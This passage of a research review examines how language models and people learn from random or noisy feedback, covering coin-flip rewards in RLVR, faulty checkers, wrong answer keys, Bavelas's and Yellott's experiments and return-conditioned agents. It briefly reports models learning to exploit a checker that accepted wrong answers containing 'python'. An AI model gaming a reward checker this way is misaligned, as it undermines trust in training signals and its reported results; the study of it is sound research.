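They also consider that the model may simply become more reliable at producing answers it could already find. Supervised training with the numbers masked had its strongest effect on roughly the same later versions of OLMo-2. Because that training uses no clipping or rewards, this result suggests that part of the effect comes from practising the task in almost any form.

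The variation between runs is a reason for caution. When Mao and colleagues gave the later version fresh random rewards in the ordinary way, it gained 26.8 points on average, but only four of eight runs reached high accuracy. Across the twelve versions they tested from this stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in three. Because the 26.8-point gain was the highest of the twelve averages, it probably overstates the typical effect. Accuracy seems to drift widely under random rewards, with a tendency to move in one direction only from some starting points.

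### Whether the model registered the randomness

In principle, a learner could have distinguished random rewards from accurate ones after a single batch, assuming Qwen's training questions were about as hard as MATH-500. In a batch of 1,024 answers, about 666 would contain code and 358 wouldn't. An accurate checker would reward 60.9% of the answers with code and 28% of those without, a difference of about ten standard errors. With coin flips, the two shares would differ by about 3 points in either direction.

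GRPO makes no such comparison. The training program calculates the advantages outside the model and uses them only to weight the update. The model never receives its rewards as input, and GRPO doesn't train it to predict them. Mao and colleagues also prove that if the rewards are random, replacing the answer key doesn't change the distribution of training outcomes.

The models behaved differently under true and random rewards. Qwen's use of code rose and then declined under true rewards, as its answers in ordinary language improved, but stayed high under random rewards. True rewards carry information about which answers are good, and this explains the difference even if nothing in the model represents whether its answers affected the reward. Changes in entropy don't show such a representation either, since clipping can cause them mechanically. None of these studies asked the models whether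 their answers had affected the reward, or searched their activations for a sign of this.

So far, the evidence fits parts of all three views. Random rewards produce an average update of zero, apart from the effects of clipping and the model's structure, as the first view predicts. Copies of the same model grow apart and often strengthen existing habits, as the second predicts. Behaviour can also change greatly without any sign that the model has detected its lack of control, as the third predicts.

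### An experiment that would decide

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by training many copies of one model with coin-flip rewards under four conditions: both clipping limits, only the upper one, only the lower one, and neither. Every copy would get the same number of updates. The model should have public training data, and the test should include both newly generated problems and older ones that the model had seen. Researchers would test the original model and each copy with the best of several prompts.

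| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Drift alone | Copies spread out, but average accuracy stays the same in all four conditions |
| Clipping | Average accuracy rises with the upper limit in place, and not without clipping |
| Memorized answers | Average accuracy rises on the older problems only |
| Prompts and evaluation | The gain mostly disappears when the original model also gets its best prompt |
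| Model strength | Repeating the experiment with stronger starting models gives larger gains, with or without clipping |

More than one prediction could be right. The experiment needs many copies of the model because the runs vary so much. If the standard deviation between copies is 20 points, 32 copies per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point difference between two conditions. Four conditions would then require 128 runs. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, so the experiment would take about 25,000 processor-hours at that scale, and less with a smaller model.

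Testing whether a model detects that its answers control its rewards would also require yoked copies. One copy would earn its rewards from a reliable checker, and its partner would receive the same rewards on the same questions whatever it answered, so the two would differ only in whether their answers affected their rewards. Researchers could train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their internal activations and test it on new pairs and unfamiliar tasks. The classifier would have to work on copies with similar accuracy and entropy, because otherwise it might detect only that one copy had become better at mathematics.

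## How partly random rewards weaken learning

Most faulty graders still reward correct answers more often than wrong ones, so ΔP for correctness is between 0 and 1. The simplest theory predicts that a model trained on such rewards learns the same things as it would from accurate rewards, but more slowly. Some experiments fit that prediction, but in others the grading errors left models worse than they were before training.

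### How two error rates shrink the reward gap

If a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, ΔP is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. This equals the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones, and it is 1 for a perfect checker.

In their main experiment, Cai and colleagues used a checker that accepted 10% of wrong answers (ρ⁺ = .1) and rejected 20% of correct ones (ρ⁻ = .2). A correct answer therefore earns .8 on average and a wrong one .1, so the gap, ΔP, is .7. The average policy-gradient update is p(1 − p)ΔP, so it still favors correct answers but is 70% as large as it would be with an error-free checker.

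Correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward when the rate of rejecting correct answers and the rate of accepting wrong ones add up to 1. This happens when the reward is a coin flip, but also when a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. If the rates add up to more than 1, wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones, and the average update makes wrong answers more likely.

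### What dividing by the group's spread does

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the errors simply multiplied every reward by .7, this division would cancel them exactly. But the faulty checker still pays ones and zeros, so the spread doesn't shrink along with the gap. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is

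ΔP / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of all answers that earn a reward. The formula assumes large groups. With ρ⁺ = .1 and ρ⁻ = .2 it gives:

| Share of answers correct | Gap, perfect checker | Gap, faulty checker | Share of the push left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |

So normalization makes the loss worse on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. For example, when 10% of answers are correct, more than half of the rewards go to wrong answers.

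### Training at six levels of noise

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They randomly flipped each program's true test result with fixed probabilities. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs per row.

| ΔP | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | Accuracy after training |
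|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| .7 | .2 | .1 | 18.6% |
| .3 | 0 | .7 | 16.0% |
| .3 | .7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | .5 | .5 | 13.4% |
| −.1 | .6 | .5 | 0.2% |

Accuracy falls as ΔP falls, which the theory predicts. Rad and colleagues also argue that any positive ΔP leads to the same final accuracy and that noise only delays it. They acknowledge that their runs were too short to test this.

False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same ΔP of .3. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas predict that a checker that never rejects a correct answer should do better, and it did worse. The advantage gap early in training explains the result better. With 12.8% of answers correct and groups of eight, the gap is about .75 when all the errors are false rejections and about .60 when they are all false acceptances.

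The collapse at −.1 is larger than the theory predicts. The push towards wrong answers there is less than a tenth as strong as the push towards correct ones under a perfect checker, yet the model lost 12.6 points in the time it took to gain 8 with the perfect checker. Rad and colleagues suggest that the worsening model wrote answers that exceeded the length limit. The software gave those answers no reward, which would have lowered ΔP further. Programs are also easier to break than to fix, so a weak push towards wrong answers may do more damage than its strength suggests.

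Noise can also lower final accuracy, however long training lasts. Many training runs use a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting version. Rad and colleagues left this penalty out of their experiments, but they calculate that with it, training settles at the point where the penalty balances the reward's push. When the reward depends less on the model's actions, that point is closer to the starting model.

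### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, a trainer can try to undo them. Cai and colleagues propose two ways.

The backward correction replaces each reward r with (r − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers it rejects. With ρ⁺ = .1 and ρ⁻ = .2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −.14. The average reward is then .8 × 1.29 − .2 × .14 = 1 for a correct answer and .1 × 1.29 − .9 × .14 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as under a perfect checker.

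The forward correction needs only ρ⁻. It weights accepted answers by ρ⁻ and rejected ones by ρ⁻ − 1, which are .2 and −.8 here. The average weight is zero for correct answers and −.7 for wrong ones, so the model improves by moving away from wrong answers.

GRPO's normalization would cancel both corrections, because each one only rescales or shifts the rewards, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation restores the original advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore don't divide by the group's standard deviation. They subtract the average reward of the group's other answers for the backward correction and nothing for the forward correction.

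In the main experiment, models trained with either the backward or the forward correction scored higher than models trained on uncorrected rewards and came close to models trained on clean rewards. In a second experiment, the checker's errors depended on the answer's format. It accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats but 45% of those in risky formats, such as decimals. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Its average fell to 17.6% after training on uncorrected rewards but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

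The fall to 17.6% is evidence against the idea that noise only slows learning, because ΔP was positive for every format (.75 for standard formats and .35 for risky ones). Uncorrected noise also damaged abilities that the training didn't target. A Llama model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, dropped from 73.9% to 43.9%, while the corrected versions stayed at about 74%.

It isn't clear that the corrections produced these gains. Subtracting the average reward of the other answers cancels ρ⁺ from the backward correction and leaves the uncorrected rewards multiplied by 1/.7, which only changes the step size. The forward correction subtracts a constant .8 from the uncorrected reward, which doesn't affect the average update. Neither correction adds information about which answers were correct. The gains may instead come from dropping the usual normalization. Comparing the corrections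 with uncorrected rewards under the same scaling would test this.

The benefit was smaller with a real checker. Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker and had a small language model re-examine about a tenth of its rejections to recover correct answers and estimate ρ⁻. Combined with the forward correction, this raised four models' average scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. Re-examining answers without the correction lowered the average for three of the four models.

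### Training on a model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key is a different kind of error from a checker that sometimes misgrades answers. Shao and colleagues collected wrong labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers and reported that, on MATH-500, a model trained on such labels scored within about 5 points of one trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied these wrong labels in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

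Zhu and Kang first examined 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent expression. To remove the correct labels, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists using a symbolic checker, and had GPT-5 judge the labels that still seemed wrong. They checked 100 of GPT-5's judgements by hand, improved its instructions, and found no errors in a fresh 100. This filtering removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems whose labels were actually wrong.

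Qwen2.5-Math-7B was less accurate when trained on these problems than when trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but it solved fewer problems when both had several attempts. The drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were wrong.

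With the wrong labels, the model's average training reward was 149% higher than with the correct ones, and its average policy entropy was 9% lower. Zhu and Kang interpret this as a loop in which the model earns rewards for mistakes it already tends to make, becomes more certain of them and explores less. Part of the higher reward did not come from learning, because the model was already likely to give those wrong answers before training.

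The reward in this case was for the wrong target, and the model could learn to earn it, so the damage is evidence that training follows links between actions and rewards, including harmful ones. With coin-flip rewards, the model's average reward would have stayed at the coin's rate whatever it learned.

Zhu and Kang also trained with random answer keys, in which each problem's answer was a random integer between 1 and 1,000. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This also rewards a wrong target, but the target is arbitrary and the model would rarely produce it at first.

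The results weaken the claim that wrong labels work nearly as well as correct ones, at least for this model. They don't refute the finding that uninformative rewards can improve Qwen, and Zhu and Kang didn't test rewards assigned by coin flip. The model trained on wrong labels did about as well as one rewarded for boxing its answers, which fits the idea that training brings out abilities the model already has.

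They found that the forward correction didn't help when half of the labels were wrong, even when they supplied the true noise rate. The correction assumes that every correct answer has the same chance of being rejected. But when a question's answer key is wrong, the checker rejects the correct answer every time.

Human labelling mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the errors they found in 372. The five models they tested were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected set.

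### Whether there is a threshold

Evidence on how much noise a model can tolerate depends on how researchers add the noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions and still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, the model learned nothing, as expected when the pooled ΔP is zero. But a Llama model collapsed at 30%, even though the pooled ΔP at that level is still .4.

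In that design, all the answers to a question keep their true rewards or all have them reversed, so ΔP for each question is either 1 or −1. Reversing the rewards of individual answers can do more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Normalization may explain the difference. On a question that the model gets right 10% or 90% of the time, flipping 10% of individual rewards leaves about 62% of the average push, while reversing 15% of groups leaves 70%.

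A checker's error rate matters much less when the model can learn to cause the error. Egashira and colleagues (2026), also covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word at the start of training, ΔP for correctness is .99, but it drops as the model learns to use the word. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word only half the time, the model didn't exploit the error.

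Not every systematic error grows like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined sets of program tests that accept some wrong programs but still favour correct ones overall. During training, false acceptances declined in one of three model families, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts, and stayed about level in the other two, even when training lasted twice as long.

### What a dose-response test should vary

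A test of how contingency affects learning should vary ΔP while keeping the amount of reward the same. One way is to choose questions that the model gets right half the time and set the checker's two error rates equal. Half of the model's answers then earn a reward at the start of training, whatever the value of ΔP. The tested values should include zero and matching positive and negative values, such as .1 and −.1, to show whether a misleading checker harms learning more than a checker with an equally large positive ΔP helps it.

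At each level, researchers should compare grading errors drawn separately for each answer, errors shared by all answers to a question, and errors tied to a feature that the model can produce. They should also compare false acceptances with false rejections at the same ΔP, on questions of different difficulty. Some runs should leave out the division by the standard deviation, and some should include a KL penalty. Training has to last long enough to distinguish delayed learning from a permanent reduction in learning. Researchers could later train the saved models on new tasks to test whether earlier training with noisy graders slows learning.

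The choice of model matters too, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Researchers would need to measure true accuracy alongside the training reward, because a rising reward can mean the model is learning the checker's mistakes. They would also need to train many copies at each level. If chance rewards strengthen habits, a growing share of copies should settle on wrong answers as ΔP falls, and an average over a few runs could hide that pattern.

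## Whether random feedback produces more complex hypotheses

People whose feedback doesn't depend on their answers may form a theory as well as a habit. The best-known example is an experiment by the psychologist Alex Bavelas, described in Paul Watzlawick's book *How Real Is Real?* (1976). Two people, separated by a partition, faced a screen and saw slides of healthy and sick cells. For each slide, they each pressed a button marked "Healthy" or "Sick", and then a light marked "Right" or "Wrong" came on. Both people's lights showed whether Person A had been right, so Person B, like a yoked copy, got feedback that didn't depend on B's own answers.

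In Watzlawick's account, most people in A's position learned to classify about 80% of the slides correctly and gave simple rules. Those in B's position came up with subtle, complicated theories. When the two explained their reasoning to each other, A was usually impressed by B's theory, and A then did worse on a new set of slides.

The account doesn't give the number of pairs or explain how anyone judged one theory more complicated than another, and Bavelas doesn't appear to have published the experiment as a paper. The experiment has a good design, but these gaps mean its result shouldn't be treated as established.

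B's feedback was also less random than it sounds. As A learned, A's accuracy rose from about half to 80%, so B's apparent accuracy rose too, regardless of what B believed. B's later theories would therefore have seemed to work better than the earlier ones, which were probably simpler. A presumably also made most mistakes on difficult slides, so B's feedback would have been correlated with how the cells looked. B's theory could then have described a real pattern in A's mistakes while being useless for recognizing sick cells.

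John C. Wright (1962) studied the question more systematically in *Consistency and Complexity of Response Sequences as a Function of Schedules of Noncontingent Reward*. Eighty people pressed buttons arranged in a circle and received rewards at random, at different rates for different groups. Wright examined people's preferences for particular buttons and the order in which they pressed them. Counting presses would reveal a favourite button but could miss a complex sequence that used every button equally often.

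Neither measure is the same as the complexity of a person's beliefs. A person may have an elaborate reason for always pressing one button, or may press irregularly without any theory. A trained network also has a learned function, meaning its outputs for every possible input, which can be complicated even if the network produces no explanation. Random feedback could affect the stated rule, the behaviour and the learned function differently.

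### Two meanings of "noncontingent"

Older papers often call feedback noncontingent when an event doesn't depend on the learner's response, even though whether the learner is correct still does. Calfee (1963) uses the word this way in *Long-Term Behavior of Rats Under Probabilistic Reinforcement Schedules*. On each trial, one of two responses was correct, and the schedule determined which one regardless of what the rat did. When one response was correct on 80% of trials, rats could be correct more often by choosing it, and they chose it first on 95% of trials.

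Before that, Calfee's 64 rats had 3,600 trials in which each of the two responses was correct half the time. On average they chose the two about equally often, but more than half of the rats strongly preferred one position, and these preferences remained after the schedule changed. This resembles the drift described earlier, in which copies diverge while their average stays the same. But rats, monkeys and pigeons often favour one side in such experiments, and a rat that chose wrongly could try again on the same trial, so the preference did it little harm. In any case, always going to one side is among the simplest possible behaviours.

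Yellott (1965), in *Some Effects of Noncontingent Success in Human Probability Learning*, separated the two meanings. Participants pressed a key to predict whether the letter X or Y would appear. The schedule fixed either how often Y appeared or how often the participant was correct. The table gives ΔP for pressing Y instead of X.

| Schedule | ΔP for being correct | ΔP for the letter Y appearing |
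|---|---|---|
| Y appears on 80% of trials, whatever the press | .6 | 0 |
| The prediction is correct on 80% of trials, whatever it is | 0 | .6 |
| The prediction is correct on every trial | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, participants have complete control over which letter appears, because the apparatus shows the letter they pressed, but they have no control over whether they are correct.

### Students who could not be wrong

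In Yellott's experiment, 55 students each made 450 predictions, and the final 50 were always correct. Only five students realized that their presses were determining the letters, and two of them had recently taken part in another experiment involving deception. The rest either noticed nothing unusual or thought they had finally solved the problem.

Of the 50 who hadn't noticed, 26 reported a pattern in the letters, not counting those who said the letter was always X or always Y. One said the letters alternated. Another described five Ys followed by two Xs, repeated, and the presses matched this pattern from the seventh trial of the final phase to the end. A third reported ten Ys and an X, then nine Ys and an X, and so on down. The most elaborate theory was based on prime numbers, with single Ys separating runs of one, two, three, five, seven and eleven Xs.

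The patterns students reported didn't always match their behaviour. Yellott counted a pattern as confirmed if the student's last two complete runs of identical presses, along with the unfinished run at the end, fit some part of it. Only 18 of the 26 patterns passed this lenient test. Some students mentioned a pattern only after the experimenter asked about one, so a few may have invented theirs for the interview.

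The patterns reflected earlier experience. In the 50 trials before the final phase, Y had appeared 80% of the time, and Ys made up 68% of the average reported pattern. One student's presses in the final phase began with Y, two Xs, Y, three Xs, and continued this way up to eight Xs in a row. This student either already had the idea when the phase began or extrapolated it from the first few presses. Yellott thought that some participants had been looking for patterns throughout the experiment and that guaranteed success let them confirm one. If so, guaranteed success revealed complicated hypotheses that people were already willing to consider, but it may not have made their hypotheses more complicated.

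Another comparison suggests the same thing. In a 1965 experiment by Arima, 40 people completed 50 trials in which the two outcomes were equally likely, then made 30 predictions that were always correct. Judging by Yellott's report, their patterns seem to have been somewhat simpler than those of his own students, who had first completed 400 trials on several schedules. The students' longer experience with hard-to-predict letters might explain the difference, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

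### Success did not make behaviour more rigid

If reward strengthens whatever came before it, students who are always correct should settle on one key. Yellott tested a model in which each outcome can move the probability of a press a fixed fraction of the way towards that outcome. When every prediction is correct, the model works like the reward-inaction rule described earlier, so each learner drifts towards always choosing the same key. With a learning rate estimated from the students' data, the model predicted that students would switch keys on about 6% of trials by the end of the final phase.

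They switched on 24%, with no consistent decline over the 50 trials. An alternative model, in which people change strategy only after mistakes, predicts this, because a person who alternates keys and is always correct keeps alternating.

Results were similar in an earlier phase of 200 trials, in which predictions were correct 80% of the time regardless of which key the students pressed. In the second half of that phase, students switched keys after 31% of correct predictions and 49% of incorrect ones. Even after ten correct predictions in a row, they switched 31% of the time. Most students didn't strongly favour either key, with 36 of the 50 pressing Y between 41% and 60% of the time.

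So failures changed these students' behaviour more than successes did. The model that learns only from mistakes is incomplete, because it implies that successive presses in the final phase are independent, and some students were clearly following fixed patterns. It also doesn't describe what the students believed. But the model suggests that if random feedback makes people's theories more complicated, the failures are probably responsible.

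### How wrong rules survive

Suppose a person follows a rule until it first fails, then replaces it. If rewards come at random with probability r, the rule survives n trials with probability rⁿ. At a reward rate of .5, a useless rule survives five trials with probability 1/32, or about three times in 100. At a rate of .8, about a third of useless rules survive five trials.

| Reward rate | Rules surviving 5 trials | Rules surviving 10 trials | Typical longest run of rewards in 100 trials |
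|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 6 |
| .8 | 33 in 100 | 11 in 100 | about 15 |
| 1 | all | all | 100 |

The last column shows why people can become so confident. In 100 trials with a reward rate of .8, a person will probably have a streak of about 15 successes and can credit it to whatever rule they were using at the time.

Random feedback doesn't itself favour complicated rules, since the rule about prime numbers has the same chance of surviving as "always press Y". The complexity may come instead from the pool of candidates. A rule that takes k yes-or-no choices to specify (k bits) is one of 2ᵏ, so there are two one-bit rules and 1,024 ten-bit rules. If a learner draws from the whole pool without preferring simple rules, nearly all the candidates will be complicated, and so will nearly all the survivors.

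Hypotheses can also grow more complex when people repair a rule after a failure instead of abandoning it. They may add an exception, such as "press Y unless the last two letters were X". Matching 20 coin flips exactly this way typically takes about 20 bits, because there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. If rewards come 80% of the time, outcomes are easier to predict and the average falls to about 14 bits, and if rewards always come, the rule needs no exceptions.

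Repairs should make rules most complicated when about half of the answers are rewarded, while confidence in a rule, simple or complicated, should be greatest when nearly all are. Bavelas's B would have gone through both stages, since A's success rate rose from about half to nearly all.

### When a rule is worth having

A rule that fits past feedback can still be worse than no rule. One way to compare them is description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to list its exceptions. The hypothesis with the smallest total is preferred.

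Take 20 lights that say "Right" or "Wrong" at random, each with probability .5. Listing them without any rule takes 20 bits. If someone considers 100 rules for predicting the lights, about two will predict at least 15 of the 20 correctly by luck. For a rule with exactly 15 correct, the total is

- log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits to say which of the 100 rules it is,
- log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits to say how many exceptions there are, and
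- log₂ 15,504 = 13.9 bits to say which five lights they are, because there are 15,504 ways to choose five from 20.

That comes to about 25 bits, five more than it takes to list the lights. The rule looks impressive only if one ignores the 98 or so other rules that did worse.

Making the rule more complicated doesn't shorten the full description, because any exception removed from the list has to be built into the rule. There are 1,024 ten-bit descriptions and 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 lights, so ten-bit descriptions can cover at most about one sequence in 1,000. More generally, the chance that such a code describes a random sequence in at least s fewer bits than the plain list is at most 2⁻ˢ, so a rule that fits random outcomes almost never shortens the description by much.

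With a real contingency, the savings grow with the number of observations. If one of the 100 rules really is correct 80% of the time, using it to describe 200 lights takes about 155 bits, compared with 200 for the plain list. A rule that was merely lucky on the first 20 lights will be correct on about half of the remaining 180, so its apparent savings disappear.

The comparison must also account for the overall success rate. If 80% of lights show "Right" whatever a person does, someone who knows that rate can describe 20 lights in about 14 bits on average. A theory that predicts success on every trial is correct 80% of the time, but it makes the description no shorter than the rate alone does. A person who counts those successes in favour of the theory makes the same mistake as someone who judges Lever 2 by its presses alone.

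However, comparing description lengths would not have corrected the student who saw a cycle of five Ys and two Xs. Listing the 44 letters from the seventh trial on takes 44 bits, while describing the cycle takes far fewer: seven bits, plus a few more to give its length. The letters did follow the cycle, because the student was producing it. An even simpler hypothesis, that the letter is always the one pressed, makes the same predictions as long as the student keeps following the cycle. Pressing X where the cycle had Y would have distinguished the two hypotheses, which fits the view that control has to be tested by intervening.

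### Random labels and random rewards

Neural networks can fit random data, and doing so makes the function they learn more complicated. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) gave 50,000 training pictures random labels from ten categories. Their networks learned the labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new pictures. Because the labels had no pattern, the networks had to store about 166,000 bits (50,000 × log₂ 10) to reproduce them.

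In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that networks learned more complex functions when trained on random labels than on real ones. They measured complexity by how often a small change to an input could change the network's answer. They also found that networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorize exceptions later, so a network whose training stops early may have a simpler function than one trained longer on the same noisy data.

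In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings, which can only be memorized, and estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorized until they approached that capacity, then relied more on patterns shared across the texts. A model's size therefore limits how much it can memorize, and a model with spare capacity has less need to find a simple rule.

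These results don't apply directly to random rewards. In the experiment with random labels, each picture kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels. That makes the experiment closer to Zhu and Kang's random answer keys than to coin-flip rewards. If the experimenters had drawn a new label every time a picture appeared, memorizing old ones would not have helped, and the best possible prediction would have been a probability of .1 for every category, which is about the simplest function a network can learn.

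RLVR with coin-flip rewards draws a new reward for every answer, so on average nothing pushes the model towards a more complicated function. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the clearest change was that Qwen's answers became more uniform, with nearly all of them coming to include code. But that is only one feature of the answers, so it doesn't show whether the function as a whole became simpler. A model that is trained many times on the same few questions might also memorize which answers happened to be rewarded most.

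### Language models that infer rules from unreliable examples

A language model can also infer a rule from its prompt without any change to its weights. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave GPT models sequences of two symbols to continue. As the prompt included more of a repeating sequence, the models' output changed abruptly from seemingly random to exact repetition, so the models could switch between treating a sequence as random and treating it as patterned. These models are now several generations old.

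*Patterns over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find rules when some of the examples are incorrect. The tasks included arithmetic, codes and operations on lists. The incorrect examples often had little effect on overall accuracy but made the models less stable. In one case accuracy didn't change, yet the consistency score was only 70%, which suggests that new successes offset new failures. The study measured whether the models found the correct rule, so it doesn't show whether their wrong rules became more complicated.

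Longer reasoning is another possible cause of bad rules. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Jin and colleagues had models infer hidden rules in variants of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack. Models that reasoned at length often did worse than models that answered directly, even though the examples were reliable. A long theory written after random feedback could be a model's usual response to a hard problem.

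No published study appears to have repeated Bavelas's or Wright's procedure with a language model. Unlike the gambling tasks researchers have given these models, such a study would mainly examine the theory a model forms, rather than its choices or its rating of how much control it had.

### Repeating Bavelas's experiment with language models

The slides could be short descriptions of invented cells, each with eight yes-or-no features. In every pair, A would get accurate feedback about a simple rule, such as "sick if the cell is dark and has two nuclei", and B would see the same cells with A's feedback. A third model would get random feedback with the same overall success rate as B's, in a fresh random order. Comparing this model with B would show how much the complexity of B's theories depends on A's improvement over time and on patterns in A's mistakes. A fourth model would get accurate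 feedback about a rule difficult enough that the model's success rate matched B's. If B's theories were no more complicated than the fourth model's, difficulty alone could explain their complexity.

After 100 cells, each model would state its rule in a small programming language, with "there is no rule" available as a short program. Researchers would delete every part that doesn't affect the program's answers for any of the 256 possible cells, then count the remaining bits, so that a wordy explanation doesn't count as a complicated rule. They would also give each model new cells without feedback and find the smallest decision tree that predicts its answers. The stated rule and the tree could differ, much as the eight students' reported patterns didn't match their presses.

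If the difference in complexity between A and B has a standard deviation of 10 bits across pairs, about 34 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 bits. Repeating the test with coin-flip rewards at rates of .2, .5, .8 and 1 would show whether complexity peaks near .5 while confidence keeps rising, as the arithmetic for repaired rules suggests.

Researchers would have to train the weights of small networks on the same feedback to examine the fitted function. They would train some networks repeatedly on one fixed set of random labels, and others on new random labels in every pass. The first group should fit complicated functions as they memorize the labels, and the second should end up predicting nearly a constant.

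Researchers could also use language models to repeat the final stage of Bavelas's experiment many times. Each A would read B's theory before classifying new cells, while a matched copy of A would read an equally long theory from another A. If the models that read B's theory lost more accuracy, the length of the theory could not be the reason.

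## Whether learners trained on recorded behaviour can tell control from luck

In Bavelas's experiment, Person B received feedback on someone else's answers. A model trained on recordings also learns from someone else's actions, but the recordings show which action came before which result, so they can reflect real effects of those actions. Even a model that predicts the recordings perfectly can still choose actions badly, because some of the correlations it has learned hold only when someone else is choosing or when luck is good.

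### A gamble that looks good in hindsight

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. A dataset records 1,000 plays by someone who chose between them by coin flip.

| | Paid 5 | Paid 1 | Paid 0 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action, 500 plays | 0 | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble, 500 plays | 50 | 0 | 450 | .5 |

All 50 plays that paid 5 were gambles. A model trained on these records to predict the action from the payoff therefore predicts "gamble" for a payoff of 5, and would do the same if trained on a million plays. The prediction describes the records correctly, but an agent that acts on it gambles every time and earns 0.5 on average, half of what the safe action pays.

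The last column has the information needed to choose well. The model chose wrongly because it used the probability of the action given the payoff instead of the average payoff given the action. The gamble does provide a little control, since the ΔP for a payoff of 5 is .1, but the model would have answered "gamble" even if only one gamble in a thousand had won.

### Models that aim for a chosen return

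This error arises in return-conditioned models, of which the best known is the Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021. It trains on recorded episodes and learns to predict each action from the current state, the recent history and the total reward that was still to come in that episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it then acts:

1. An operator sets a target for the total reward, or return.
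2. The model predicts an action from the target, the state and the history, and the agent takes it.
3. The environment returns a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the target and goes back to step 2.

According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), operators generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return to push the model towards high rewards. This makes sense in a deterministic environment, where actions that earned a high return once will earn it again, but if chance matters, a high target can select the luckiest episodes.

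A model trained on recorded behaviour can miss even a modest target return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, used a game with three actions, which the recorded player chose equally often. One action always paid 1. Another paid 1 half the time but lost 2.5 on average. The third never paid 1, so two-thirds of the episodes that paid 1 came from the safe action and one-third from the losing gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies those proportions and averages 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3, or about −0.17.

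In tests by Paster and colleagues, the Decision Transformer averaged at most −.02 on this game, whatever target they gave it. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the best possible score was 1, it reached .57, while a method that estimates the value of each action reached .70. Training on all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5% of them made no difference. They point out that most standard benchmarks are nearly deterministic, which had hidden the problem.

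*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) proves that the approach works if the environment is nearly deterministic, the recordings cover the target return, and the targets are consistent from one step to the next. Its bound on the lost return includes the term εH², where H is the number of steps and ε is the chance that a step departs from a deterministic rule. For 20 steps worth up to 1 point each, this term is .4 points when ε is .001. When ε is .05, it is 20 points, the most the agent could earn, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

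### Separating choices from chance

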